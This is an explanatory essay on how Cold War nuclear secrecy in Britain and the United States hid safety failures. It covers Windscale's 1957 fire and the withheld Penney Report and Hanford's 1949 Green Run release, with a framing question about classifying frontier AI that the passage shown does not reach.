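# How nuclear secrecy hid safety failures, and whether classifying frontier AI would do the same

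## Nuclear secrecy and who was able to check safety

Nuclear secrecy is the set of laws and practices a state uses to keep knowledge of its nuclear weapons from other states and, as a result, from most of its own citizens. The United States developed it during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Britain adopted a similar system for its postwar bomb programme. Both countries made their weapons in large industrial plants full of materials that could injure workers and people living nearby. The laws and fences that kept spies out also determined who could find out whether the plants were safe.

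The United States and Britain made plutonium for bombs in much the same way. Reactors bombarded uranium with neutrons, which turned some of it into plutonium, the explosive metal in many nuclear bombs. Chemical plants then dissolved the used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Hanford, in Washington state, and Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, both had reactors and chemical plants. Rocky Flats, near Denver, Colorado, shaped plutonium into bomb parts.

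### How information became secret

In August 1946 the U.S. Congress transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also created a category of information called restricted data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with all data on producing plutonium or enriched uranium and using them to generate power. Information left the category only if the AEC decided that publishing it would not harm the country's defence.

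Government information ordinarily becomes secret when an official judges it sensitive and marks it, but restricted data needed no such judgement. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of the American system, explains that officials came to call this data "born classified" because whatever fits the definition is secret from the moment it exists, and the government can only choose to release it. The definition also covers information that doesn't belong to the government, so a private researcher could in principle work out something that fits it and then have no right to keep it. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop their own research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four complied.

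Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could bring a death sentence, if a jury recommended it. A person without that intent, but with reason to believe that the disclosure would help a foreign nation, faced up to ten years in prison. In *Loose Talk*, an essay on the historian Alex Wellerstein's study of American nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) notes that earlier government secrets had been temporary, whereas this law made a whole subject secret indefinitely. Congress relaxed the test for releasing restricted data in 1954, mainly so that industry could build power reactors, but the category is still in the U.S. Code.

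Congress made no exception for safety data. Records of what a plutonium plant released through its chimney had health uses, but they could also help someone estimate how much plutonium the plant made. The US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which reported in 1995 on Cold War experiments and radioactive releases, found that Hanford officials had worried about this kind of inference from figures on contamination in the local river. Because safety data could be a real military secret, it is hard to tell afterwards why someone withheld it.

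To see such material, a person needed both a clearance and a need to know. A clearance is an official finding that a person can be trusted with secrets. Under the 1946 Act, the FBI had to investigate each person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC then decided whether to let that person see restricted data. Need to know means that even someone with a clearance may see only what the job requires. The Army had enforced this rule so strictly during the war that perhaps one Manhattan Project employee in a hundred knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon, according to a guess by Wellerstein that Shapin reports. An outside safety inspector therefore needed permission from the AEC, which owned the plants, to see the secret parts of them.

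Britain's law was narrower on paper, covering only plants and processes. The UK Parliament's *Atomic Energy Act 1946* made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to describe an atomic plant, its purpose or how it worked to any unauthorised person without the consent of the Minister of Supply. The minister judged whether the information was important for defence, and had to give consent if satisfied that it was not.

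Ministers told Parliament very little. In May 1948 A. V. Alexander, the Minister of Defence, confirmed that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but when a member asked for more, he replied that giving it would not be in the public interest, according to Hansard (1948), the official record of debates. The following year George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, would not say whether Britain could make a bomb. Hansard (1949) records him saying that basic atomic research was open and that defence projects were always secret, "for obvious reasons". Another member then asked why Britain's ability should be a secret when everybody knew that the Americans and the Russians could make one.

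### The owner as inspector

Under self-regulation, the body that runs a plant also judges whether it is safe. The U.S. Congress wrote this arrangement into the 1946 Act more or less as a matter of course. The AEC was to own every plant able to produce plutonium or enriched uranium in bomb quantities, but it could hire private contractors to operate them. General Electric ran Hanford after the war, and Rockwell later ran Rocky Flats. Each contract had to require the company to report to the AEC, submit to frequent inspections by AEC employees and obey the agency's safety rules. The inspectors therefore worked for the same agency that wanted the plutonium, in an amount the President set each year.

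Internal oversight could still improve safety. When the AEC took over in 1947, it ordered a review of the plants, and its advisers concluded that the risks accepted in wartime were no longer appropriate. By 1949, ACHRE found, Hanford's daily emissions of radioactive iodine had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. The Commission did this without an outside regulator, but that also meant no regulator could stop it from making exceptions to its own practice.

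In 1975 a reorganisation split the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the policing of commercial nuclear power so that the industry's promoters would no longer regulate it. The commission did not take over the weapons plants, which went to a short-lived agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy (DOE). This arrangement was still in place two decades later. A government notice in the Federal Register (1995) describes the department as one that "self-regulates many aspects of nuclear safety", and *Department of Energy* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, criticised the department for relying on its own staff to keep its plants safe.

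In Senate testimony as Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary attributed self-regulation to the urgency of weapons work and "the need for secrecy" at the plants (O'Leary, 1995, *FY 1996 Budget for Nation Security Program*). She had just appointed a committee to advise on bringing in outside regulators, so she had some interest in presenting the old system as a relic of the Cold War. Her testimony is still a plain account of the system's origins from the head of the department that had inherited it.

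By then the description was only partly true. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that advises on safety at the weapons plants, responded to that committee's work in *Report of the ACER* (1995). The report objected that environmental laws had already done much of what the reformers wanted. It argued that at sites where the main job was now cleaning up, the trouble came from too many regulators with overlapping roles. Self-regulation had lasted longest in nuclear safety, while pollution law had given outside inspectors a claim to enter. The Rocky Flats case shows what happened to that claim at a secret plant.

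Britain also made its nuclear operator responsible for safety when Parliament created the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) in June 1954. The Authority, which took over Windscale, had a duty to ensure that radiation from its premises hurt nobody. The only substantial outside check was on radioactive waste. For an initial seven years, the Authority could discharge waste only with the approval of the housing and agriculture ministers, who could send people in to take samples. The ministers had no such power over how the Authority ran its reactors.

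Local councils were less able to check safety. When they used their ordinary powers over pollution, the law required them to treat the Authority's waste as "conclusively presumed not to be radioactive to any significant extent". At sites the government had declared prohibited places under the Official Secrets Act, only police, customs and tax officers, and officials specially authorised by a minister, could insist on entering. Anyone else with a legal right of entry needed the Authority's consent or, failing that, permission from the Lord President of the Council, the minister who oversaw the Authority.

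The Windscale fire changed this for almost everyone except the UKAEA. It led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Yet eight years after the fire, the UK Parliament's *Control of certain nuclear installations and operations*, the first part of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, restated the licensing rules and required any person "other than the Authority" to have a licence to run a reactor. The UKAEA did have to compensate anyone it injured, on the same terms as a licence holder.

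### Five ways to keep a failure quiet

Strictly, classification is a government's legal marking of information as secret, so that only people with a clearance and a need to know may see it. People often use the word for all official concealment. Withholding is broader and means keeping a document from the public by any route, even if it contains no classified information. Keeping inspectors out is a separate practice that can prevent a document from being written in the first place.

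| Tool | Who decides | What can undo it | Where it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official or, for restricted data, the law itself | Declassification, sometimes after a public request | Hanford |
| Decision not to publish | A minister | A later government decision, or the opening of old state papers | Windscale |
| Refusal of entry | The plant's owner or contractor | A search warrant, a court ruling or a new law | Rocky Flats |
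| Court seal | A judge | A further court order | Rocky Flats, after the raid |
| Commercial confidentiality | A company | A subpoena, or a law that compels disclosure | Little part in any of the three |

The differences matter most to people trying to obtain the information. The Hanford release stayed classified until 1986, but officials had written a full report on it, and members of the public obtained that report in stages through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request US government records and sue if an agency refuses. At Windscale, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, decided to withhold the committee of inquiry's account, known as the Penney Report. The committee finished it on 26 October 1957, and the public first saw it in January 1988. Britain had no freedom of information law in those years, so anyone who suspected that something was missing had no legal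 means of requesting it.

Barring inspectors from a site is harder to overcome than withholding its records, because nobody can request a measurement that no inspector took. The FBI needed a criminal search to get inside Rocky Flats, and a federal court then sealed the records of the grand jury that heard the evidence. Those records could not be obtained under FOIA, which applies to executive agencies, not courts.

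Commercial confidentiality played little part in the nuclear cases because the contractors owned so little. Congress had transferred the government's atomic plants, materials and technical processes to the AEC and barred patents on inventions useful solely for making bomb material or weapons. The companies that build AI models own them, so commercial confidentiality is their first means of withholding information.

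### Hazard, purpose and means

ACHRE separated three things that a government can hide when it exposes people to a risk: the existence of the risk, the purpose of the activity, and the technique. When the government tested atomic bombs, for example, it kept the bomb's design and many of the tests' specific aims secret, but it could still warn the public that something hazardous was about to happen. It did so in many cases, though not all.

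The committee argued that a good reason for one kind of secrecy does not automatically justify others. People warned of a radioactive cloud can stay indoors, change what they eat or leave, even if they don't know how a bomb works. ACHRE did not claim that one kind of information can always be disclosed while another stays secret. A public warning may also alert a foreign intelligence service, and the committee accepted that national security might sometimes justify releasing radioactivity in secret, even though the secrecy could increase the danger to those exposed.

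In two of the three cases, a large part of the hazard was iodine-131, a radioactive by-product of reactors. When a chemical works dissolves used fuel in acid, the iodine escapes as a gas and goes up the chimney unless something traps it. It settles on pasture, cows eat the grass, and people, above all children, take it in with the milk. It then concentrates in the thyroid gland. Its half-life, the time in which half of any quantity decays, is about eight days, so only about one part in 2,400 remains after 90 days. This is why plants stored used fuel for months before dissolving it, and why a warning not to drink local milk is useful only if it comes within days. Plutonium-239, the main hazard at Rocky Flats, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so contamination with it is effectively permanent. Scientists of the period measured how much radioactive material was present or had escaped in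 curies, one curie being 37 billion atomic disintegrations a second, but the harm depends on how much of the material gets into people.

The three cases are the 1957 fire at Windscale, where the government rewrote the accident report before publishing it; the 1949 Green Run, when Hanford deliberately released radioactivity without warning the public; and Rocky Flats, which refused inspectors entry on security grounds until the FBI raided it in 1989. The question is whether a government that classified frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) would hide safety failures in the same way.

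## Windscale, 1957: an accident report rewritten before publication

The fire at Windscale in October 1957 remains the worst nuclear accident in British history. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (Hampshire, 2025) lists it at level 5 on the international scale of nuclear accidents, which runs to 7. Officials banned local milk within days, and within a month the government had published an account of the causes. That account was a version of the Penney Report that the investigators had rewritten for publication, and Macmillan withheld the original.

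### Wigner energy and the fire

Windscale's two reactors, then called piles, were large blocks of graphite with horizontal channels through them. Workers loaded the channels with uranium cartridges, each a rod about 30 centimetres long in an aluminium can. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the fuel, and the air then went up a 120-metre chimney.

Graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the nuclear reaction going, but the neutrons also knock carbon atoms out of position in the graphite crystal. The displaced atoms store energy, as a bent spring does. This stored energy is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner. If the graphite gets warm enough, the atoms slip back and release the energy as heat. That heat can free more atoms nearby, so a large store may come out quickly. American scientists had warned the British about Wigner energy, but British engineers had little experience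 of it until one of their own piles heated up for no obvious reason.

The operators' remedy was to release the energy deliberately, in a procedure they called a Wigner release. They turned off the main fans, ran the reactor at low power until the graphite passed about 250 °C, and waited for the atoms to settle back into place. They had done this eight times on Pile No. 1 before October 1957, and each time the energy had become harder to release.

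The ninth release began on 7 October with nuclear heating. Temperatures then fell across most of the core but kept rising in one channel, 20/53. The operators concluded that most of the graphite still held its stored energy, and on the morning of 8 October they heated the pile a second time. This time temperatures rose throughout the core, which suggested that the release was working.

The pile should then have cooled slowly. Early on 10 October the temperature at one sensor was still rising, and it eventually reached about 400 °C. The operators increased the airflow to bring it down. Detectors in the chimney then picked up radioactivity, which suggested that a cartridge had burst, as cartridges had before. But fuel was burning, and the extra air was feeding the fire. The remote gear for scanning the channels had jammed, so two men in protective clothing went to the front of the reactor,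 took out an inspection plug and saw red-hot metal.

Tom Tuohy was deputy to the site's manager, Gethin Davey, according to Nuclear Engineering International. He climbed to the top of the reactor to look down at the back of the core. Workers made a firebreak by pushing out the undamaged cartridges around the blaze, but the burning ones would not move. Carbon dioxide from Calder Hall, the new power station next door, had no effect. By 1:30 a.m. on 11 October, about 11 tonnes of uranium were on fire.

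The crew tried water next. This was dangerous because molten metal can strip the oxygen from water and leave hydrogen, which might have exploded. They fed hoses into the channels above the fire and turned on the water, but the flames died down only after Tuohy had also shut off the air. Water ran for another day until the pile was cold. Later inspections showed that the uranium had burned and that the damage to the graphite was local.

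Filters near the top of the chimney stopped much of the radioactive dust. John Cockcroft, who led the project team, had ordered them after work on the chimneys had begun. They became known as Cockcroft's Folly because many people thought the delay and expense were a waste. The filters stopped less of the iodine because a uranium fire releases it as a vapour, according to *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of radioiodine chemistry.

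### The milk ban

The restrictions on milk began on 12 October, two days after the men saw the glowing fuel. Officials first impounded milk from within about 2 miles of the plant, EBSCO reports, and extended the area as they found iodine farther away. At its largest, the area covered about 200 square miles and 1,100 farms. The agriculture minister later told Parliament that 440 farms were free to sell again on 31 October, 350 more on 4 November, and the last 310 on 23 November (Hansard, 1961). By then, 42 days after the restrictions began, a little over five half-lives of iodine-131 had passed and less than 3% of the iodine remained.

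Officials set the limit at 0.1 microcuries of iodine-131 per litre of milk. They aimed to keep a child's thyroid dose below 200 milligray, according to *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024). A gray is a measure of the radiation energy that tissue absorbs. Farmers and dairies poured some three million litres down drains. If everybody obeyed the ban, it roughly halved the total thyroid dose to people in Cumbria.

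Not everybody did, or at least some children had drunk local milk before it took effect. Scientists measured iodine in the thyroids of 125 people living downwind, 29 of them children. The children had typically received a few tens of milligray, but the highest dose was 160, and by a later estimate a child who wasn't measured could have received 360.

Local people also complained of delay. Frank Anderson, an MP who had visited the area, told the Commons on 29 October that the public had heard nothing for many hours. He was probably right about the first hours. But the milk ban was a prompt public warning about the main hazard, and it came from the same secret weapons programme that would soon withhold the accident report. The warning gave farmers and parents the information they needed without revealing what the pile was making.

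### What the committee found

On 15 October the UKAEA, with Macmillan's approval, appointed a committee of inquiry under Sir William Penney, the physicist who had led the design of Britain's bomb. The other members were the deputy director of the UKAEA's research establishment at Harwell and two professors from its panel of engineering consultants (Hansard, 1957). None of the four belonged to the branch that ran Windscale, but all had ties to the UKAEA.

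Members of Parliament objected to this before they knew what the committee had found. George Brown, a Labour member, asked for a second inquiry under a scientist less closely involved in the work and its security. Brown argued that because people learned so little about such matters, it was disproportionately important who investigated them. Macmillan replied that he could think of nobody with Penney's knowledge who was not directly concerned with that part of the work. He had wanted the quickest report from the most competent people.

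The committee sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October 1957, interviewed 37 people, examined 73 exhibits and reported the next day. The *Journal of Radiological Protection* printed the full text in 2017 as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

Penney and the others concluded that the primary cause was the second nuclear heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too rapidly. They also found that the operators had no real manual for Wigner releases, a regular procedure that they carried out largely from experience.

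The instruments could also understate the temperature. The thermocouples were placed where the fuel was hottest in normal running. During a release the fans were off and the heat collected elsewhere, so the hottest fuel could be in places with no thermocouple. The true temperature rise could be 40% greater than the recorded one, so a recorded rise of 80 °C could mean a real rise of about 112 °C. In that case, the fuel would also have been heating 40% faster than the operators believed.

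This makes it harder to say how much blame the operators deserved. They may well have heated the pile too fast, but their instruments could not have shown them how fast. They also had precedent for the second heating. When the inquiry asked about it, it was told that staff had reheated the pile several times before with no serious ill effects, according to an exchange reproduced by Daxue Sun, an engineer at Sellafield, as the site is now called.

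Despite the committee's explanation, Lorna Arnold concluded in her history of the accident, *Windscale 1957*, that its precise cause was still unclear, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Arnold spent 30 years working with atomic energy papers closed to the public. One open question is the part played by cartridges that held no uranium fuel. The government had promised a hydrogen bomb on a tight schedule, so the UKAEA had loaded Pile No. 1 with cartridges of lithium and magnesium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts a nuclear explosion. Both metals burn easily, and staff had warned about them. According to Sun, Penney accepted that such cartridges had spread the fire but still held that the operators had started it.

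The committee called the response to the emergency prompt and efficient, found no immediate damage to anyone's health, and thought later harm most unlikely.

### What the government published

Macmillan presented a White Paper (Cmnd. 302), a formal government report to Parliament, on 8 November 1957. According to Hansard (1957), he told the Commons that it contained "a less technical version" of the report on the cause, which Penney's committee had prepared itself, and the committee's account of the measures to protect workers and the public. He also listed comments from the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, and an annex on why the new civil power stations were safe.

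Members therefore knew that a fuller report existed and that they were not getting it. Macmillan gave his reasons in a memorandum at the front of the White Paper, and Lord Lawson read the memorandum out in the Lords two weeks later. Macmillan said the report was a technical document about a defence installation and assumed considerable knowledge of the pile. "It would not be in the national interest to publish the report," he wrote (Hansard, 1957).

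The same memorandum summarised the UKAEA's view of the cause. Next to the committee's findings, Macmillan's memorandum and his statement that day look like this:

| Matter | Penney Report | Macmillan's memorandum or statement |
|---|---|---|
| Second heating | The primary cause: too soon and too rapid | "Faults of judgment by the operating staff" |
| Instructions | No real operating manual | "Weaknesses of organisation" |
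| Thermocouples | In the wrong places for a release; true rise up to 40% above the reading | "Inadequacies in the instrumentation" |
| Cartridges for bomb material | Helped to spread the fire | No mention; a routine maintenance operation at a "military installation" |
| Emergency response | Prompt and efficient | Praise for the staff's courage and resourcefulness |
| Health | No immediate damage; later harm most unlikely | No evidence of significant harm |

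Macmillan acknowledged nearly every kind of failure in the report, but in terms too general to act on or dispute easily. A reader told of weak organisation would not guess that the men had no manual. The operators looked no better in his version than in the original. If anything, the wording protected the Authority, because a fault of judgment can be attributed to a particular person, unlike a weakness of organisation. Tuohy remained furious with the officials who had told the Americans that his staff caused the fire. Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out* reports that Arnold's history also contradicts the White Paper's criticism of some of the Windscale staff.

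Macmillan's denial of any experiment was accurate but narrow. When Harold Davies, a Labour MP, asked whether something unusual had been going on, Macmillan answered that no special experiment, civil or military, was in progress at the time of the release. He did not mention that the pile's load of tritium cartridges was new and had a military purpose.

The rewritten version inside the White Paper was much more informative than the memorandum. Viscount Stonehaven, who had no evident expertise, worked out from it that the scanning gear needed a flow of air and so could not have been used during a release even if it had not jammed. The operators must therefore have relied on the thermocouples and a power meter. He thought these would be enough if they were placed or calibrated correctly, which came close to identifying the weakness Penney had found. He also noticed a passage suggesting that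 the scanning gear might have been out of order since earlier releases, and asked the minister about it.

Stonehaven then suggested that the Authority carry out releases in winter, when cows were indoors eating stored feed, or announce the date so that farmers could bring them in. He also suggested adding a representative of the farmers' union to its local liaison committee. He could make these suggestions only because the government had published how a release worked and how the iodine reached people. He called the White Paper "exemplary" and saw no whitewash in it.

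News reports were more critical of the Authority. *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire*, the BBC's later summary of the day's news, reports that the inquiry blamed human error, poor management and faulty instruments. It also mentions a recommendation that officials assess public health risks faster after such an accident. Asked on film whether people or equipment had failed, Penney told Reuters (1957) that both had.

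Davies had also asked Macmillan for a completely independent committee in case anything like this happened again. Macmillan said that he had chosen Sir Alexander Fleck, an industrialist, to lead three further committees on the accident and the Authority's organisation. But he admitted that complete independence was difficult because the real experts were all "in one way or another, employed under the Atomic Energy Authority". Secrecy was a large part of the reason, since almost nobody in Britain could have learned how a plutonium reactor behaved without joining the programme.

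In July 1958 the government published the final report of Fleck's technical committee. According to Hansard (1958), it recommended better instruments and other changes to Pile No. 2 before anyone attempted another Wigner release there. The Authority never restarted the pile. The need for better instruments was therefore public nine months after the fire, but the document that first described it in detail stayed closed for another thirty years.

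It is therefore only partly right to say that Macmillan "suppressed" the report. He disclosed the accident, its general causes, the main route by which it could harm people, and several critical findings. He withheld the committee's original text and the evidence behind it, so outsiders could not check the published version against them.

### Why Macmillan withheld the report

In late October Macmillan was returning from Washington with President Eisenhower's proposal to restore the exchange of nuclear information, which British governments had wanted for more than a decade. The American law of 1946 that created restricted data had also cut Britain off from most American nuclear knowledge, despite the wartime partnership, and Congress had to change that law before the exchange could resume. Penney's report reached Macmillan in the same week.

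Macmillan wrote in his diary that publishing the report to the world, and especially to the Americans, "might put in jeopardy our chance of getting Congress to agree", in the version that Sun quotes. He then decided to recall all the copies. Sun's article is a short retelling with no references and a few muddles, but Arnold's history, which draws on the official papers, gives the same motive. Richard Wakeford, the editor of the journal that printed the report, also told Davies (2017), in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, that Macmillan feared the failings would endanger cooperation, which resumed the following year.

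Macmillan's diary is better evidence of his motive than the memorandum to Parliament, because he had less reason to make his reasoning look better in a diary. The two do not quite contradict each other, since restoring the American exchange was a defence interest of a sort and a prime minister could honestly have called it the national interest. But most members would have taken that phrase to mean that the report contained secrets useful to an enemy, while the diary passage is about what an ally might think of British competence.

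Macmillan had been a little more candid on 29 October, the day after the UKAEA received the report. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, asked him to make sure the government hid nothing except on security grounds. Macmillan promised to consider it, then added that he was also interested in maintaining the "tremendous, unique reputation" of British atomic scientists.

Macmillan was also warned about the effect at home. When the state papers opened, LBC/IRN's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) reported on radio that he had ordered the rewrite after warnings that the original would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. Britain was building civil power stations and hoped to export them, and members of Parliament raised both points in the debates. The diary explains why he kept the original from Congress in particular, but concern about public confidence also gave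 him reason to withhold it.

A copy of the report survived the recall in an atomic energy file, which the Public Record Office at Kew opened in January 1988 under the rule that released most state papers after thirty years. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, told Parliament that departments had still withheld a limited number of papers (Hansard, 1988). The 234-page transcript of the witnesses' evidence came out later, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*.

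Cecil Parkinson, Thatcher's energy secretary, told the Commons that the newly opened papers held nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that was not already public (Hansard, 1988). Four White Papers had appeared within a year of the accident, and some 70 reports had followed. He said that none of the papers still withheld dealt with causes or consequences, but when a member asked what they did deal with, he declined to say. He had a fair point about how much was in print, but members had to take his word about the withheld papers, as their predecessors had taken Macmillan's in 1957.

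### Strontium and polonium

Earlier in 1957, before the fire, Windscale had released strontium-90, a fission product with a half-life of about 29 years. The body treats it like calcium and stores it in bone. In January 1989 Lord Hatch told the House of Lords that this release had contaminated more than 800 farms, that the public had gone on drinking their milk, and that the government had concealed it. Baroness Hooper, answering for the government, confirmed an unplanned release but denied that the papers opened that month were the first report of it. Hansard (1989) does not record her saying when it was first reported.

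Lord Hailsham, who was in the government in 1957 as Lord President of the Council, accused Hatch of misleading the House. He pointed out that officials could not have destroyed all that milk without the fullest publicity. This is a good answer about the fire, but it does not address the strontium, because Hatch's complaint was that nobody had destroyed the milk in that earlier case. Hatch also read out a minute in which the home secretary, R. A. Butler, wanted to avoid a parliamentary debate on radioactivity. Hooper suspected that Hatch had got his material from a newspaper, but she conceded that the secrecy of the 1950s would be quite inappropriate for a modern civil programme.

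If Hatch's figure is right, the strontium release affected nearly three-quarters as many farms as the October milk ban did. Nobody in the debate gave the level of contamination, so the number of farms alone cannot show how dangerous the milk was. But the release is a more serious example of secrecy than the rewritten report, because farmers and families near the plant knew about the iodine in October and could avoid it, while on Hatch's account they had no chance to avoid the strontium.

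Over the years, fuel cartridges had also burst inside the piles or missed the water channel behind them, and some had released radioactive particles through the chimney. Frank Leslie, a scientist, found radioactivity around the site and in the nearby village, and managers kept his results even from the plant's own staff.

Besides iodine, the fire had sent polonium-210 up the chimney. Windscale made it for the devices that started the chain reaction in early atomic bombs. Polonium emits alpha particles, which skin can stop but which do a lot of damage inside the lungs. By one estimate, the fire released 8.8 terabecquerels of it (about 240 curies), a small fraction of the iodine's radioactivity. The government could not have explained the polonium without revealing something about what the pile was for, so it kept the hazard secret too.

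### How the estimates changed

For many years the standard estimate of the iodine release was 740 terabecquerels (20,000 curies). Scientists later reworked the contamination data and arrived at 1,800 terabecquerels (about 49,000 curies), nearly two and a half times as much. McNally and colleagues use the later figure.

In 1957 a government minister, David Renton, told the Commons that the Medical Research Council considered it "in the highest degree unlikely" that the accident had harmed anybody (Hansard, 1957). Government estimates did not include the polonium until 1983, when they put the eventual number of cancer deaths at 33. In 1988 a revised official estimate raised that to about 100 deaths, plus roughly 90 non-fatal cancers.

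The opening of the archives does not explain these changes, because the estimate that first included polonium came out five years before the public saw the Penney Report. Such estimates also depend on how much risk scientists assign to each unit of radiation, and that assumption has changed too, so the rise from 33 to 100 does not measure a newly uncovered release.

Scientists estimated that the fire gave people across Europe a total thyroid dose of about 26,000 person-gray. (If 1,000 people each receive 0.01 gray, the total is 10 person-gray.) From this, one researcher tentatively predicted about 60 thyroid cancers, or roughly one for every 400 person-gray. The part of Cumbria within 50 kilometres of the plant received 3,200 person-gray of the total, which gives about eight cancers. McNally and colleagues note that a later risk figure would raise these predictions by a third. None of these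 cancers can be matched to a particular patient, because a thyroid cancer caused by the Windscale fire looks like any other.

McNally and colleagues looked for the extra cases among 56,086 people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. They grouped these people by how much iodine had fallen where their mothers lived, and counted the thyroid cancers in each group from 1981 to 2020. They found none among the 643 people born in the most contaminated area, five among the 4,066 in the intermediate area and 80 among the 51,377 elsewhere. The rate in the two contaminated areas combined was 0.68 times the rate in the rest of the county (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.56).

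This is somewhat reassuring. At the rate for the rest of the county, the most contaminated area would have had about one case in those forty years, so finding none means very little. The two areas together would have had about seven cases, compared with the five observed, but the confidence interval still includes an increase of about 50%. The count began 24 years after the fire because earlier cancer records were incomplete, so it would have missed any earlier cases.

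The milk ban may partly explain the low numbers, since it cut the doses most likely to cause thyroid cancer in children. It could not reduce the dose from polonium that people had already breathed in, and a study of thyroid cancer cannot test the predictions for lung cancer.

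## Hanford, 1949: a radioactive release without public warning

Eight years before the Windscale fire, staff at Hanford deliberately released several thousand curies of iodine-131 in a single night. Nobody warned the people living downwind, who did not find out about the release for 36 years. Staff called the operation the Green Run because it used "green" fuel, which had spent little time cooling after leaving the reactor.

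### Why the Air Force wanted a large release

In 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower assigned the Air Force to detect Soviet nuclear tests from a distance. In early September 1949 its air-sampling aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb, which had exploded on 29 August. Hanford's radiation-safety staff also found some of the debris. One of them, chemical engineer Jack Healy, had put an air filter on a nearby mountain for another purpose. He took the readings home for the weekend and used the rate at which the radioactivity was fading to work out that it came from a recent explosion. Air Force specialists arrived the night he reported it and took away his samples and data, as he recalled in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995).

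American officials now wanted to know how many bombs the Soviet Union could make, which depended on how much plutonium it was producing. If instruments could detect a plutonium plant's radioactive gases from far enough away, the Air Force might be able to find the Soviet plants and estimate their output.

It had already tried this on American plants, flying 20 surveys at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and three at Hanford between November 1948 and March 1949. The instruments followed Oak Ridge's gases for up to 17 miles but lost Hanford's within two, according to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993). Hanford now released too little to be a useful target. The survey team's report of April 1949 recommended repeating the Hanford flights with the plant's filters disconnected, according to Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992). The idea of a dirtier release therefore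 predated the Soviet bomb, which made it more urgent. On 25 October, representatives of the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric met at Hanford and agreed on a plan.

### The night of 2 December

By 1949 Hanford had three ways of limiting the iodine that fell on the surrounding land. Staff let used fuel cool before dissolving it, and dissolved it only in weather that would disperse the gases. From 1948 they also passed the exhaust through scrubbers, which washed out an estimated 90% of the iodine.

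Herbert Parker, who ran radiation safety at the site, did much to bring about the longer cooling times. His assistant Carl Gamertsfelder recalled, in the Department of Energy's *Tenure at Oak Ridge and Move to Hanford*, that the first fuel had cooled for about 35 days and that Parker lobbied until the cooling time reached 80 or 90. Parker had also refused to work for anyone whose job was to produce plutonium, so his group became part of the medical division. Increasing the cooling time from 35 days to 90 cuts the iodine about 115-fold. Adding the scrubbers brings the reduction to more than a thousandfold, about as much as Hanford's daily emissions had fallen since the war.

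The Green Run's planners gave up two of these protections by using fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and leaving the scrubbers off. GAO explains that the short cooling time imitated Soviet plants, which the Americans presumed to be less efficient or less careful.

The planners set weather conditions for the release. They wanted a temperature inversion, in which warmer air lies over cooler air, to keep the gases off the ground but low enough for the plane to track. They also wanted no rain, fog or low cloud, and a light or moderate wind from the west or south-west. ACHRE found that these conditions were meant mainly to help the aircraft follow the plume, but that they were similar to the plant's normal rules for limiting local contamination.

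Late autumn weather delayed the release. Michele Gerber, a historian of the site, says in the Nuclear Museum's *Environmental Studies* that Defense Department officials waited two or three weeks for a clear day and never got one. Healy, who had drawn up the plans, remembered postponing the run for several nights until a meteorologist gave him a reasonable forecast. At about ten in the evening, he phoned the plant and told the operators to start dissolving the fuel.

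At first the wind blew north, over thinly populated country. Around two in the morning it died down completely, then reversed and carried the gases down the Columbia River over Richland, Pasco and Kennewick, towns that depended on Hanford for their living. The timing was especially unlucky because iodine comes out of the fuel later than the other gases. Healy tried to get the Air Force lieutenant out of bed to send the plane up, but the lieutenant said he would wait until morning. The plume hung over the area for several days until a storm moved it on. Gerber says it also rained, which would have brought more iodine to the ground.

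Two contractor officials responsible for the test later disagreed about who had judged the weather acceptable. One told GAO that the contractor's people had. The other said that the AEC had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force made the decision. Healy told interviewers in 1994 that the decision was his and that the Air Force had not pressured him. His account fits the rules at Hanford, where General Electric's safety staff had day-to-day authority over when to process fuel. He also had no obvious reason to take the blame for somebody else's decision. But he was describing a night 45 years earlier, and he warned the interviewers that his memory was fallible.

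Healy did describe another kind of pressure. In ordinary production, waiting for better weather made the fuel safer because its iodine decayed. The Green Run needed that iodine, and after two days of delay Healy worried that the fuel would soon be useless for the test.

### How much iodine escaped

Together, the two changes increased the iodine-131 release about 5,900-fold. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.04 days, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. Cooling the fuel for 16 days instead of 90 left out 74 days of decay, or about 9.2 half-lives, so the fuel held about 590 times (2^9.2) as much iodine-131 as it would have after normal cooling. Scrubbers that remove 90% of the iodine let a tenth through, so turning them off multiplies the release by ten.

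Healy and his colleagues had predicted a release of almost 4,000 curies, but the test report recorded about 7,800. By the same calculation, that fuel would have released between one and two curies if the plant had handled it normally.

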